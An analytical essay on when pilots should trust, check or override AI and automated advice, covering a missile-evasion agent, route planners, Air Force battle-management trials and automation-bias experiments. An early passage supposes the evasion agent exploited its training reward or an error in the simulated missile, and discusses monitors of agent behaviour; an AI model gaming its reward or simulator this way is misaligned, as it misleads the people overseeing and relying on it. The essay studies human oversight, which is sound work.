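An aircraft turns mainly by tilting its lift. For a left turn, a pilot normally banks left and pulls the stick back, which accelerates the aircraft towards its roof. Banking right and pushing the stick forward accelerates it towards its belly, which then points down and to the left. So the agent's method does produce a descending left turn.

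It has one clear drawback. An F-16 can take about 9 g in a pull but only about 3 g in a push, and people tolerate negative g badly. But it can also save time. To accelerate down and to the left at 45 degrees, a pilot who wants to pull must first roll 135 degrees to the left. One who is willing to push needs to roll only 45 degrees to the right. If the aircraft rolls at 180 degrees per second, the push starts half a second sooner. Ignoring the time the g forces take to build up, the aircraft moves this far in the desired direction:

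| Time since the decision | Bank right and push at 3 g | Bank left and pull at 9 g |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8 metres | 3 metres |
| 1.4 seconds | 19 metres | 19 metres |
| 3 seconds | 111 metres | 223 metres |

The push is better in the last second or so before the missile arrives and clearly worse if there is more time. A pilot would have to know the time to impact fairly precisely to tell which case applied.

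Whether the agent gained anything from the manoeuvre is unclear. A long outside turn doesn't look like a way to save half a second. Perhaps the training rewarded escape and gave little or no penalty for negative g, so a push scored as well as a pull. In that case the agent had not discovered a new tactic, and it had not malfunctioned either. The manoeuvre may also have exploited an error in the simulated missile, in which case it would fail against a real one.

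### What would justify cancelling

A pilot in that cockpit can't work out the best evasion in the time available. He can notice that the manoeuvre is strange, but that may be weaker evidence of a fault than it feels. For example, if an agent made a serious mistake in 5% of evasions, and 80% of its mistakes but only 10% of its sound manoeuvres looked strange, then about 30% of its strange manoeuvres would be mistakes.

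Cancelling is also risky, because the pilot takes over an aircraft in an unusual attitude with less time left. If he survives 80% of sound manoeuvres and 30% of mistaken ones when he leaves them alone, and 50% of the time when he takes over halfway, he should cancel only when the chance of a mistake exceeds 60%. A manoeuvre's strangeness alone puts that chance at only 30%, so he needs a further sign that is at least three and a half times as likely to appear when the agent is wrong as when it is right.

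Some signs are strong enough to justify overriding the agent, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. For instance, the pilot may see the missile on the left while the aircraft turns as if it were on the right. But a maneuver that no pilot would choose is evidence only that the agent learned differently.

Lockheed Martin says the students also gave feedback on algorithms that monitor how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. A warning from such a monitor could be the further sign a pilot needs, since it would suggest that the agent has met conditions outside its training. The absence of a warning is less informative, because if the push was a mistake the agent had learned in the simulator, its behaviour in flight would still match the simulation.

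Pilots could do much of this judging before take-off. A pilot who has watched an agent push into a left turn twenty times in a simulator, and seen how those encounters ended, will no longer find it strange. He can then save his attention for situations the simulator did not contain. Auto-GCAS avoids the problem by flying the recovery that pilots already know. Designers of an evasion agent could do the same, but they would have to give up any manoeuvre that is better *because* pilots don't fly it.

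All this assumes that the pilot is watching, but pilots often hand over the flying because they have other work to do. Smith and Schnell (2026) studied this situation in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*. Pilots worked on combat tasks during live aerial manoeuvres while a simulated agent appeared to control the aircraft. The researchers measured where the pilots looked, their workload, their performance and their trust. A system that helped the pilots divide their attention improved task performance, reduced workload and increased trust. More trust makes a pilot safer only if the agent is reliable, so a useful next step would be to plant faults and count how many the pilots catch.

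The act of cancelling is getting easier. In July 2026, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA (2026), announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a new control kit. The pilot on board changes between human and AI control with a single switch. He can then carry out a decision sooner, though he still needs as long to make it.

### Refusing the option with the best average

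A pilot might also object to advice even when the agent is working as designed, because he thinks the best option on average is not the best one for him now.

Engineers from the aircraft maker Saab and a Swedish university designed an aid that shows what such advice could look like. Scukins, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Based Situation Awareness for Multiple Missiles Evasion*, simulated 50,000 encounters for each of eight compass directions and trained neural networks to predict how far the missile would miss. The display, meant for operators of uncrewed aircraft, colours each direction by its predicted miss distance. When several missiles are in the air, it uses the smallest predicted distance for each direction. The safest direction is the one where that distance is largest.

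An aid for pilots should rank escape options by the chance of survival rather than by the average miss distance. Training of this kind pushes a prediction towards the average of cases the network cannot distinguish. If a northward escape ends in a hit 30% of the time and otherwise in a miss by 3 kilometres, its average miss distance is 2.1 kilometres. A southward escape that always ends in a miss by 500 metres has a much lower average, but it is the better choice because the missile never hits.

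Even if it does, the simulation may have left something out. The Saab aid does not model jamming or decoys, which The Aviationist lists as part of real missile evasion, and its designers say its predictions will be too optimistic if the missile is better than they assumed. But an omission matters to the pilot's choice only if it changes which option is best. If a better missile cuts the chance of survival from 80% to 50% for a left turn and from 60% to 40% for a right turn, the pilot should still turn left. Relying on his own judgment would not avoid the problem, because he probably learned to evade missiles in simulators and exercises that also left things out.

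A search through a huge number of simulated missions tends to favour manoeuvres that the simulator overrates. Suppose twenty manoeuvres all really work 70% of the time, and the simulator's estimate for each is off by a random error of typically 5 percentage points. The manoeuvre with the largest error in its favour will look best, and will appear to work about 79% of the time. Unfamiliar manoeuvres deserve more suspicion because pilots have never tried them outside the simulator. Randomised training and a second, independent simulator both reduce the effect. Pilots can do little about it in flight, so the people who approve the agent have to check for it.

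The mission may also matter more than a slightly higher chance of survival. Scukins and colleagues say that the lowest-risk option is often to ignore the mission entirely. In *A medium range air combat game solution by a pilot advisory system* (1989), Shinar, Siegel and Gold describe a pilot who has a winning position when the enemy fires. He survives by evading, but he may lose his chance to fire, and the enemy may get away. Suppose turning left gives a pilot a 90% chance of survival but ends the mission, while turning right gives him an 80% chance and lets him finish the mission if he survives. He should turn right if finishing the mission is worth more than an eighth of the value of the aircraft and its pilot.

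This is a sound reason to refuse advice based only on survival. It is much weaker if the designers have already included the value of the mission, because the pilot would then count it twice. He has to know which kind of advice he is getting. He can weigh the mission against the risk himself if the display shows the risk of every direction, as the Saab aid does, but not if it gives only a single command to turn left.

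### An opponent who can guess the turn

If every aircraft flies the turn with the best record, an enemy can learn to expect it. The table below shows the pilot's chance of survival in an invented game where the enemy sets each missile for either a left or a right turn.

| | Missile set for a left turn | Missile set for a right turn |
|---|---|---|
| **Pilot turns left** | 60% | 90% |
| **Pilot turns right** | 80% | 40% |

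If the enemy has so far used both settings equally often, 75% of aircraft that turned left have survived, and 60% of those that turned right. A machine trained on that record will always recommend left. Once the enemy notices and sets every missile for a left turn, survival falls to 60%. If aircraft instead turn at random, going left four times in seven, about 69% survive whatever the enemy does. Game theorists call such a random choice with fixed probabilities a mixed strategy.

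The mathematician Rufus Isaacs worked on this problem for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *The Problem of Aiming and Evasion*, he imagined a ship that moves one step left or right at a time, and a bomber whose single bomb takes a while to fall. If the bomber knows every move except the latest, the ship should toss a coin before each move, which keeps the chance of a hit at one half. If the ship is ever 60% likely to turn left, the bomber can wait for that moment, bomb the left side and hit with a probability of 60%. Any fixed plan would be "ruinous" once the bomber had learned it.

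Tossing a coin is no longer the ship's best strategy when the bomb takes two moves to fall, because the ship will be back where it started half the time and the bomber can aim there. In *On Discrete Evasion Games with a Two-Move Information Lag*, Ferguson shows that the ship should continue in the same direction with a probability of about 62% and otherwise reverse. The chance of a hit is then at most 38%.

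Missiles also have a delay. Mudrik and Oshman (2026), in *Comprehensive Approach to Directly Addressing Estimation Delays in Stochastic Guidance*, explain that after an abrupt manoeuvre, the missile's estimate of the target's motion stays out of date until its software detects the change. Shinar and Forte (1991), in *On the optimal pure strategy sets for a mixed missile guidance law*, report that earlier work on a missile chasing an aircraft with noisy information found that a mixed strategy was best for the aircraft.

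The objection is correct, but it is a reason to put the randomness into the machine. The software can draw left or right with the proper probabilities, and the pilot should then follow whatever it recommends. If pilots replace half of the recommended right turns with left turns because left has the better record, aircraft turn left 79% of the time, and an enemy who notices can reduce survival to 64%. People who try to be unpredictable by following their instincts also tend to fall into patterns.

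A pilot whose machine always recommends turning left needs to know whether the enemy has already adapted. In the game above, turning right is better only if more than five missiles in seven are set for a left turn. A briefing on new enemy missiles could convince him of that, but the predictability of his turn alone should not.

Being predictable may not matter against many missiles. A missile that follows a fixed guidance rule reacts to the aircraft's movements but does not learn its habits. *Bang-Bang Evasion* (Mudrik and Oshman, 2025) simulated a target that kept choosing between its hardest left and hardest right turn according to its estimate of the missile's state. Against a missile using proportional navigation, it did better than targets that switched sides at random, wandered or weaved. The calculated turns worked better than random ones because the simulated missile could not learn.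 Missile designers can learn an aircraft's evasion patterns over months or years, so predictability is a bigger concern for the people who maintain an air force's evasion software than for a pilot with one missile behind him.

### What the flights did not test

Have Remy provides no success rate to compare with a pilot's. Some of its scenarios left no way to escape, so even a full count of hits and misses would be a poor measure of the agents' skill. No group of pilots flew the same scenarios unaided. The crews took over at points fixed in advance, so the project did not measure how often pilots would override an agent they disagreed with, or how often they would be right.

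Researchers could answer that question with the same equipment. Pilots would fly the scenarios with both sound and deliberately faulty agents, without knowing which was which, and would override them whenever they saw fit. Because the missile exists only in software, engineers could then rerun each encounter from the moment of the override and see where the agent would have taken the aircraft.

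## Military pilots given recommended routes and plans

A pilot in the Have Remy aircraft could only take over or let the agent fly. Route planners and targeting aids instead make a recommendation and wait for a response, so the pilot often has time to examine the advice. Researchers have given such aids to military pilots in simulators and judged their trust partly by how the pilots acted.

### Four fighter pilots and a route planner

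*Make automation G.R.E.A.T (again)*, a 2022 French study by Donnot, Hauret and colleagues, tested how fighter pilots use PathOptim, a program that plans routes through enemy air defences. Four pilots with Mirage 2000 experience flew a simulated Mirage mission in which they had to cross hostile territory below 10,000 feet, bomb a target on time and return without coming under fire. PathOptim offered three kinds of route. Green routes stayed out of range of surface-to-air missiles as much as possible, red routes were the fastest even if they crossed a missile's range, and amber routes were a compromise.

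Missile sites appeared and disappeared during the flight. PathOptim did not update its routes automatically, so after each change the pilot had to refresh the program, then choose and fly a route. As a check, the researchers added soldiers with rocket launchers, a threat that PathOptim did not account for. The pilots knew the program's limitations, so they had no good reason to use it to find a route around the soldiers.

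The researchers replayed each mission, with eye-tracking data and radio recordings, and classified what the pilot had done:

| Behaviour | Classification |
|---|---|
| Refreshed PathOptim and followed a helpful route | Trust |
| Refreshed it but followed none of its routes | Too little trust ("defiance") |
| Neither refreshed it nor followed a route | Too little trust ("distrust") |
| Did not refresh it when he needed a new route | Too much trust |
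| Refreshed it because of the soldiers | Too much trust |

All four pilots bombed the target and survived. They followed PathOptim's routes for 62% to 73% of their flying time. Each pilot produced 6 to 13 events to classify, so a single event changes a pilot's results by 8 to 17 percentage points. The share of events that counted as fitting trust ranged from 33% to 82%. The figures combine the soldiers with the other threats, so they can't show how well the pilots kept the planner's limits in mind.

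Donnot and colleagues observed that trust tended to increase with use. This may partly reflect how they counted, because every extra consultation added an event. A pilot who showed appropriate trust in two of six planned events would score 33%. If he also consulted PathOptim five more times and followed a helpful route each time, his score would rise to 64%, even though he had handled the planned events no better.

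Classifying a refusal as too little trust also assumes that the pilot had no good reason for it. The researchers' recommended improvements suggest that pilots sometimes did. One was that a planner should account for the surroundings, for example by routing an aircraft through a valley instead of over the hills. A pilot who leaves the recommended route to use a valley has noticed something that the planner didn't account for. The researchers also wanted the planner to show pilots how far they could stray from a route, or how late they could be, before that route stopped being the best one.

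### Complying, verifying or rejecting

A pilot who doubts a recommendation can check it before deciding. Counting only how often pilots accept or refuse advice doesn't capture this, because a pilot who examines the evidence and then agrees is counted the same as one who complies without checking. It makes sense to treat verifying as a separate response from complying and rejecting, as researchers did in a 2023 experiment with people directing search-and-rescue drones. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) followed up that work in an F-16 simulator.

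The participants were 14 military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and 14 people with almost no flying experience. Each directed four uncrewed wingmen from a tablet in the cockpit during attacks on enemy air defences. A mission lasted at most 15 minutes and included five contacts, each a real target or a decoy. Software combined the wingmen's sensor data into a confidence score for each contact, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. The experimenters made some scores misleading, but participants could check a score against the readings from individual wingmen.

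Checking is worthwhile if

(1 − *m*) × *q* × *F* > *c*

where *m* is the accuracy of the advice, *q* is the share of wrong recommendations that a check catches, *F* is the harm of following wrong advice and *c* is the cost of the delay. This assumes that a check never leads the pilot to reject good advice. If the advice is right 80% of the time and a check catches three errors in four, the pilot should check when following wrong advice is more than about 7 times as harmful as the delay. If the advice is right 98% of the time, the threshold is about 67. A check is useless if the same decoy fools all four wingmen, because their individual readings will then agree.

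Scielzo and Lin report that compliance differed strongly between missions, but they do not report how often participants verified the recommendations. Their compliance figures therefore count blind obedience and considered agreement together.

The tablet also recorded participants' trust, which they could rate from 1 to 5 at any time. The scale blinked after 45 seconds to prompt a new rating. Trust averaged 3.82 in the two missions with mostly accurate recommendations and 2.37 in the two with mostly inaccurate ones. Compliance was also higher when the advice was mostly accurate. But the tablet helped participants adjust their trust by showing them after each decision whether they had been right, which a pilot in combat may not learn for hours, if at all.

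According to the paper's text, one mission had three accurate recommendations followed by two inaccurate ones, and another had three inaccurate ones followed by two accurate ones. Participants trusted the system more in the mission that began with accurate recommendations, and Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchors trust. But that mission also had more accurate recommendations in total, which could explain the result just as well. The paper's overview of the missions instead lists that mission as inaccurate throughout, though the trust scores fit the text better.

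The running score did not significantly predict either compliance or correct identification of the contacts. A longer trust questionnaire after each mission did, with correlations of 0.48 for compliance and 0.41 for correct identification. These correlations don't show that trust changed behaviour, because accurate advice gave participants reason both to trust it and to follow it, and following it led them to the right answer.

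The paper's discussion nevertheless describes both trust measures as related to performance. Both researchers work for CAE USA, which develops military training and paid for the study, and they recommend that other researchers use the running score. The discussion makes the company's own measure look better than the results do, though company authorship doesn't make the data wrong.

On a questionnaire about technology in general, the pilots expressed more trust than the novices, averaging 3.96 out of 5 compared with 3.58. This is a little surprising, since test pilots reported being suspicious of Auto-GCAS at first. However, the pilots were 50 years old on average and the novices 33, so the difference may have had little to do with flying.

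### Seventeen Army aviators

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested more directly whether pilots who say they trust automation also use it more. The researchers, from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, studied 17 active-duty aviators who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. In four computer-based trials of about five minutes each, the aviators had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle radio communications at the same time. Automation could take over any of the four tasks, and the experimenters set its reliability at 70% in two trials and 90% in the other two.

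They recorded three behaviours. *Delegation* meant switching on the automation without a prompt. *Compliance* meant switching it on after a prompt, which appeared when the aviator's performance on a task fell below a threshold. *Reliance* was how long the automation ran. This measure doesn't show whether the aviator stopped watching the task, so someone who checked the automation constantly would score the same as someone who ignored it.

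The aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general trust in technology before the trials, and another about their trust in this automation after each trial. Those with more general trust also reported more trust in the automation, but neither measure predicted delegation, compliance or reliance.

The task and the workload were better predictors. The aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They followed prompts more often when they were busier, with an average workload rating of 20.8 when they complied and 15.9 when they did not. A busy pilot may accept help from a machine he distrusts because he has no time to do the task himself, in which case his compliance reflects his workload more than his trust.

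The 17 aviators are too few to rule out a moderate link between trust and behaviour. If a group this size showed a correlation of exactly zero, the true correlation could still plausibly be anywhere between about −0.48 and 0.48. The ratings after each trial add data, but they come from the same 17 people. The finding is more believable because Scielzo and Lin's running score also did not predict compliance, and students in a laboratory test of manoeuvre advice showed only a weak link.

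The aviators used the automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels were good enough, and relying on either would be sensible if the aviators would have done worse without help. Alternatively, the aviators may not have noticed the difference. A system that is right 70% of the time has a 38% chance of getting at least eight out of ten cases right, so a short trial can easily make it look better than it is. The experimenters also varied reliability by changing how quickly and precisely the automation worked, which is harder to notice than a plain mistake.

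Performance improved by about one point for every 10% more time that the automation ran, but the aviators did not report a lower workload. Ranes and colleagues think the aviators kept monitoring the automation, so they may have been checking it in ways that the data do not show. The researchers recorded eye movements, which could help to show whether this happened, but did not analyse them in the report.

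Aviators who switched on the automation unprompted used it for longer than those who responded to prompts. Ranes and colleagues take this as evidence that a sense of control matters. Timing may explain some of the difference, because a prompt appears only after performance has dropped, when less of the trial remains.

None of the pilots in these three studies could be hurt. Real danger might make them check advice more carefully, or make them feel they had no time to check. The French pilots spent 62% to 73% of the time on a recommended route, but that is therefore a poor guide to what they would do in war. Comparisons within a study probably carry over to war better. For example, danger seems unlikely to stop busy pilots from accepting more help than idle ones.

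### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has also tested software that proposes plans to air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a mission. It ran three experiments in 2025, in a series called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The first, in April, was about deciding which actions are possible and permissible against a target or other object. The second matched weapons to targets, and the third produced whole courses of action. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* dates the second to September and the third to December, but Air Force photographs and news reports from the time place them in July and September.

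Public accounts of DASH 2 differ more seriously. The Air Force's own account is Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the series. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude, a member of that team.

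| Account | Speed | Number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henley | Under 10 seconds | 30 times as many as human teams | On par with humans |
| Ohlund in DefenseScoop | 16 times faster | 30 times as many | Error rates similar to humans' |
| Claude in Breaking Defense | 8 seconds, against 16 minutes | 10, against 3 | Not all of them viable |

Claude's timings imply that the software was 120 times faster at producing a set of plans. Breaking Defense calculated 400 by comparing the number of plans produced per second. Ohlund's figure of 16 may include more of the process, such as an operator reading the options and choosing one, although he attributed the speed to the machines' recommendations. The option counts may also cover different things, since Claude seems to describe a single problem, while two of the software teams each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems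 in an hour.

Software-generated plans can be as good as those of human teams and still often fail. One team's software produced valid recommendations about 70% of the time, and a single correction would have raised that above 90%.

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports a much larger difference for DASH 3. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their courses of action were viable and tactically valid. The software took under a minute, and the best tool reached 97%. But Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately given the operators unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. The operators had to remember about 20 pages of briefing material and work with unclassified approximations of the systems they knew. The company behind the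 best tool had prepared all the data for its software beforehand.

Choosing the best of several tools also inflates its measured score. If seven tools all produced valid plans 85% of the time and judges assessed 20 plans from each, the top-scoring tool would score about 95% on average by luck alone. Luck of that size can't explain the whole gap between 48% and 97%, but it is a reason to expect the same tool to score below 97% next time.

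Breaking Defense says the Air Force evaluated the plans. Neither account names the judges, defines "viable" or says whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on operators' performance and workload in DASH 2, but that doesn't show who scored the plans in either experiment. One operator in DASH 3 described some outputs as "80% solutions" that made a good starting point, so a plan rated viable may still have needed more work.

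The series continued in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported faster decisions in a related experiment. *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) dates another DASH event to July. Henley, in an article of the same title, explains that Air Force software assessed runs at that event in real time, both with and without the companies' tools. Such measurements make the timing easier to compare, but someone still has to decide whether a plan would work.

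That judgment also determines how much time the software saves. The software in DASH 2 took eight seconds, 120 times faster than the 16 minutes human planners took. Suppose an operator needs one minute to check each plan and 70% of the plans are valid. He would find a valid plan after about a minute and a half on average, including the software's eight seconds, which is about 10 times faster than the human planners. Checking all ten plans to find the best one would take just over 10 minutes. He must also be able to recognise the errors. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Claude's example of software that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. An operator who knows that weapon well might notice the error at once, but one who has never used it could check the plan for a minute and still approve it.

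## Airline and instructor pilots given advice that is sometimes wrong

An air battle manager who checks a software-generated plan may approve it despite a flaw he could have found. To measure how often pilots make this kind of mistake, researchers put them in a simulator with an aid that usually works and make it give wrong advice at chosen moments. They leave other evidence in the cockpit that would reveal the error, because following the aid counts as automation bias only if the pilot had a way to detect the error.

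Researchers have difficulty choosing how often the aid should be wrong. If it is wrong half the time, pilots soon stop believing it and no longer behave as they would with a working system. A single error gives researchers only one observation per pilot of the response to wrong advice, and professional pilots are expensive to recruit.

### The engine fire that was not there

In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 1998, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and two colleagues had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator with a modern computerised cockpit, in which some automated functions failed. At one point the display showed a false message that an engine was on fire. The engine instruments stayed normal, and the other warnings that accompany a real fire did not appear. All the pilots who received the message shut the engine down.

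In a questionnaire, the pilots said that such a message alone would not be enough to establish that there was a fire. They thought it would be safer in that case to reduce the engine to idle and continue the approach. Yet when they described what they had done, about two thirds remembered at least one other sign of fire that the simulator had never given them.

The shutdown alone is weak evidence of bias. An airliner can land on its remaining engine, but a real fire may destroy the aircraft, so a cautious pilot might act on a small chance that the message is true. The false memories are more worrying, because a pilot who remembers a confirming sign believes he checked and has no reason to check more carefully next time. His account would also mislead an accident investigator. The experiment can't show whether the pilots misread the instruments at the time or filled in the missing signs later,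 when asked for their reasons.

Mosier and Skitka also looked for remedies. Telling pilots they would have to justify their performance made no significant difference, although pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. In a follow-up published in 2001, crews of two made about as many such errors as pilots flying alone.

### Ice on the wing or on the tail

In the engine-fire experiment, a cautious pilot could justify obeying the false message. In-flight icing is a stricter test because the wrong response makes the danger worse. If ice causes the wing to stall, the pilot has to lower the nose and add power. If it causes the tail to stall, the nose drops by itself, and the pilot has to pull back and retract the flaps.

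Pilots often have little information for judging whether ice has formed. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey in which 93% of 386 regional airline pilots named visual checks as their main way of detecting ice. But pilots can't always see the tail, and at night they may see very little. Only about 6% of the 6,407 pilots who were sent the survey replied, and those with a bad icing experience may have been more likely to do so.

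Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a *status display* that showed where the ice was, and one had a *command display* that showed how to respond. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tail and four with none. The aid was right 70% of the time. The simulator also reproduced the shaking that ice causes in the airframe or the controls, so a pilot with wrong information could feel evidence against it.

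Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. Inaccurate information made them do worse than pilots with no aid, especially if it came as a command or the type of icing was unfamiliar. Bragg and colleagues, whose programme included the experiment, give these stall rates as an example:

| Information from the aid | Approaches with a stall |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
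| Inaccurate | 89% |

They do not specify whether the aided figures cover one display or both, or how many approaches each percentage is based on. Pilots without an aid avoided a stall 70% of the time, so the physical signs were usually enough. Yet pilots with a wrong aid, who had the same signs, stalled about three times as often.

These rates also show how reliable an aid has to be before it is worth having. Let *A* be the stall rate with accurate information, *W* the rate with wrong information and *B* the rate without an aid. The aid prevents more stalls than it causes if its reliability *r* satisfies

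*r* > (*W* − *B*) / (*W* − *A*)

With the figures above, *r* has to exceed 83%. At the 70% used in the experiment, the overall stall rate would be about 39%, so these pilots would have done better without the aid. The calculation assumes that the three rates apply to all the approaches and that pilots would treat a more reliable aid the same way. In practice they would probably trust it more and check it less, which would raise both *W* and the threshold.

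Wrong commands probably do more harm than wrong status reports because a pilot told to "pull" can act without thinking about the tail at all. If the display reports only that there is ice on the tail, the pilot still has to work out that he should pull, and may notice that the airframe is shaking and not the controls. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, a group that included Sarter, thought a command might be better for an urgent problem such as a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions, and a status display better when there is more time or a wrong action would have very serious consequences. An impending tail stall near the ground fits both cases, since it is urgent and the wrong action could be fatal.

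### Showing how sure the aid is

A pilot who knows only that an aid is right 70% of the time cannot tell whether a particular piece of advice is right. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, therefore gave some pilots a continuously updated reading of the system's confidence. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots flew 28 approaches each with an icing aid based on a neural network. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other also saw the confidence reading.

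Pilots with the reading had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. The reversals may matter most, because the engine-fire pilots never reconsidered a decision they believed they had confirmed. A low reading gives pilots reason to treat their first action as provisional and watch how the aircraft responds.

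An example with invented figures shows how much such a reading could help. Suppose an aid has high confidence in half of all cases and is right in 95% of them, and has low confidence in the other half and is right in 45%. A pilot who is right 65% of the time on his own in both kinds of case should follow the aid if he knows only its average of 70%. If he can see its confidence, he should follow it when the reading is high and rely on himself when it is low, which makes him right 80% of the time with the same aid.

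The gain disappears if the confidence reading doesn't separate good advice from bad. If the aid is right 70% of the time at either confidence level, the same pilot is right in only 67.5% of cases, because he rejects half of the advice for no good reason. *Beyond Recommendations* notes that well-calibrated confidence is often hard to achieve and that a model can be wrong with high confidence. A neural network might make this error with a kind of ice that was not in its training data.

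McGuirl and Sarter had no group without an aid, so their experiment can't show whether an aid with the confidence reading was better than no aid. Reversing also helps only if the first mistake is survivable. A pilot may have a few seconds to try something else when ice makes the controls shake, but not after turning into a missile.

### A route that the map contradicts

A display can also show the limits of advice by presenting the range of workable actions and letting the pilot choose. *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2022) compared this approach with a direct recommendation in a study at Delft University of Technology. Eight helicopter pilots, five with private licences and three with commercial or more advanced ones, flew a simulated helicopter around areas of bad weather. They had to find the shortest safe route to each target and judge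 whether they had enough fuel.

All three displays had the same map, with targets in grey and bad weather in red. The plain version added only direct routes and distances. The advisory version drew one recommended route around the weather. The constraint version showed where the pilot could turn and how much distance each choice would add.

It did so with ellipses around the direct line to the target. An ellipse has two foci, and the distances from any point on it to the two foci always add up to the same total. If the helicopter is at one focus and the target at the other, every turning point on the ellipse therefore gives a route of the same length. For a target *D* kilometres away and a detour of *k* kilometres, the ellipse is widest halfway along, where it reaches

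½√(2*Dk* + *k*²)

kilometres to either side. If the target is 10 kilometres away, a pilot can turn 2.3 kilometres to the side of the midpoint at a cost of only 1 extra kilometre. A 4-kilometre detour lets him go 4.9 kilometres to the side. The display drew ellipses for detours of 1, 2, 3 and 4 kilometres and highlighted the turning points that avoided the weather. For later legs, it drew a single ellipse that shrank as the pilot committed reserve fuel.

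The software behind both aids evaluated only routes with a single turn. The researchers created two kinds of situation that it could not handle. In one, the shortest route ran through a gap between two weather areas and needed two turns. In the other, a new weather area appeared on the map but the software did not account for it, so the recommended route ran straight through it. With the new area there, going round the other side was shorter.

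| Pilots who chose the best route | Plain map | Advisory display | Constraint display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between weather areas | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| New weather area | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Total | 14 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

The difference in the gap situation was statistically significant, but the difference with new weather was not after Friesen and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran. The 16 situations also came from only eight pilots, so they provide less evidence than if each had come from a different pilot.

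Still, all eight pilots found the gap on the plain map, and six of them missed it when the same map showed a recommended line. The line removed no information, but it probably stopped them searching because it gave them a route that worked.

No pilot followed a faulty route into bad weather. In the case with the new weather area, the four pilots who chose badly changed the recommended route enough to avoid the danger but kept its general direction, which made their detour longer. A count of overrides would have included their choices as successes for human judgment, even though the advice they rejected still influenced them.

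Of the seven pilots with usable fuel estimates, three wrongly expected to have enough fuel to complete that leg with the advisory display, and all three had chosen the longer detour. One pilot made this mistake with the constraint display and none did with the plain map. But the advice was useful in the situation its designers had planned for. On the course without new weather, the advisory display produced no overestimates of how far the fuel would last, while each of the other displays produced several.

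The pilots nevertheless liked the advisory display best, especially when new weather had made its route visibly wrong. Friesen and colleagues had expected them to prefer the constraint display in such cases. They suggest that pilots who are busy flying a helicopter by hand welcome anything that reduces mental work, and that even a wrong route gives them a starting point. A few pilots remarked in flight that they should have gone the other way, but most were unaware that they had chosen worse routes, so their preference can't be used to judge which display is safer.

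The constraint display did less harm than a recommendation but no better than the plain map, so the study gives no evidence that showing the limits improved decisions. The pilots found the ellipses hard to learn and laborious to use, and some never set a turning point with them. More training might have helped. The display did have one advantage: when the software overlooked the new weather, the highlighted area became unreliable, but the ellipses still gave correct distances. By contrast, a pilot who finds one mistake in a recommended route has to plan again.

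### Choosing a diversion airport

The diversion experiment in *Beyond Recommendations* also compared recommending an action with informing the pilot. The 32 airline pilots each used one of four versions of a tablet aid, with eight pilots per version. The first showed a plain table of airports with their weather, runways and distances. The second ranked the airports in an emergency and recommended up to three. The third, *continuous support*, gave no recommendation but highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, at nearby airports throughout the flight. The fourth provided continuous support and added recommendations once an emergency began.

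The planted error came when Hamburg airport closed. The versions of the software that gave recommendations ranked Hanover first, but they did not account for traffic, and every other aircraft bound for Hamburg might divert there too. The pilots knew that the software used only the information in its table, and they had no reason to hurry.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved after an engine failure, compared with the plain table |
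|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 | |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Only the increase from one pilot to six was statistically significant. The two-pilot difference between recommendations and continuous support could easily be chance, since a difference at least that large would appear about 60% of the time if the two versions were equally good. These numbers don't show that continuous support prevents overreliance.

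Four of the eight pilots chose Hanover with a version that never recommended it, and the highlights may have been the reason. The software marked slightly wet runways at Berlin and some other airports in red, although the pilots considered them harmless. One pilot said that red intuitively "doesn't look so good" to him and that he had looked at Hanover for that reason. Pilots with the plain table saw the same runway reports and hardly mentioned them. A display can therefore steer a pilot without recommending an action, because choosing what to colour red involves judging what matters.

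Two pilots in the recommendation group avoided Hanover because of the traffic. Both had ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options. This fits the idea that recommendations narrow a pilot's thinking, but these two may have been more careful pilots who would have thought of the traffic with any version.

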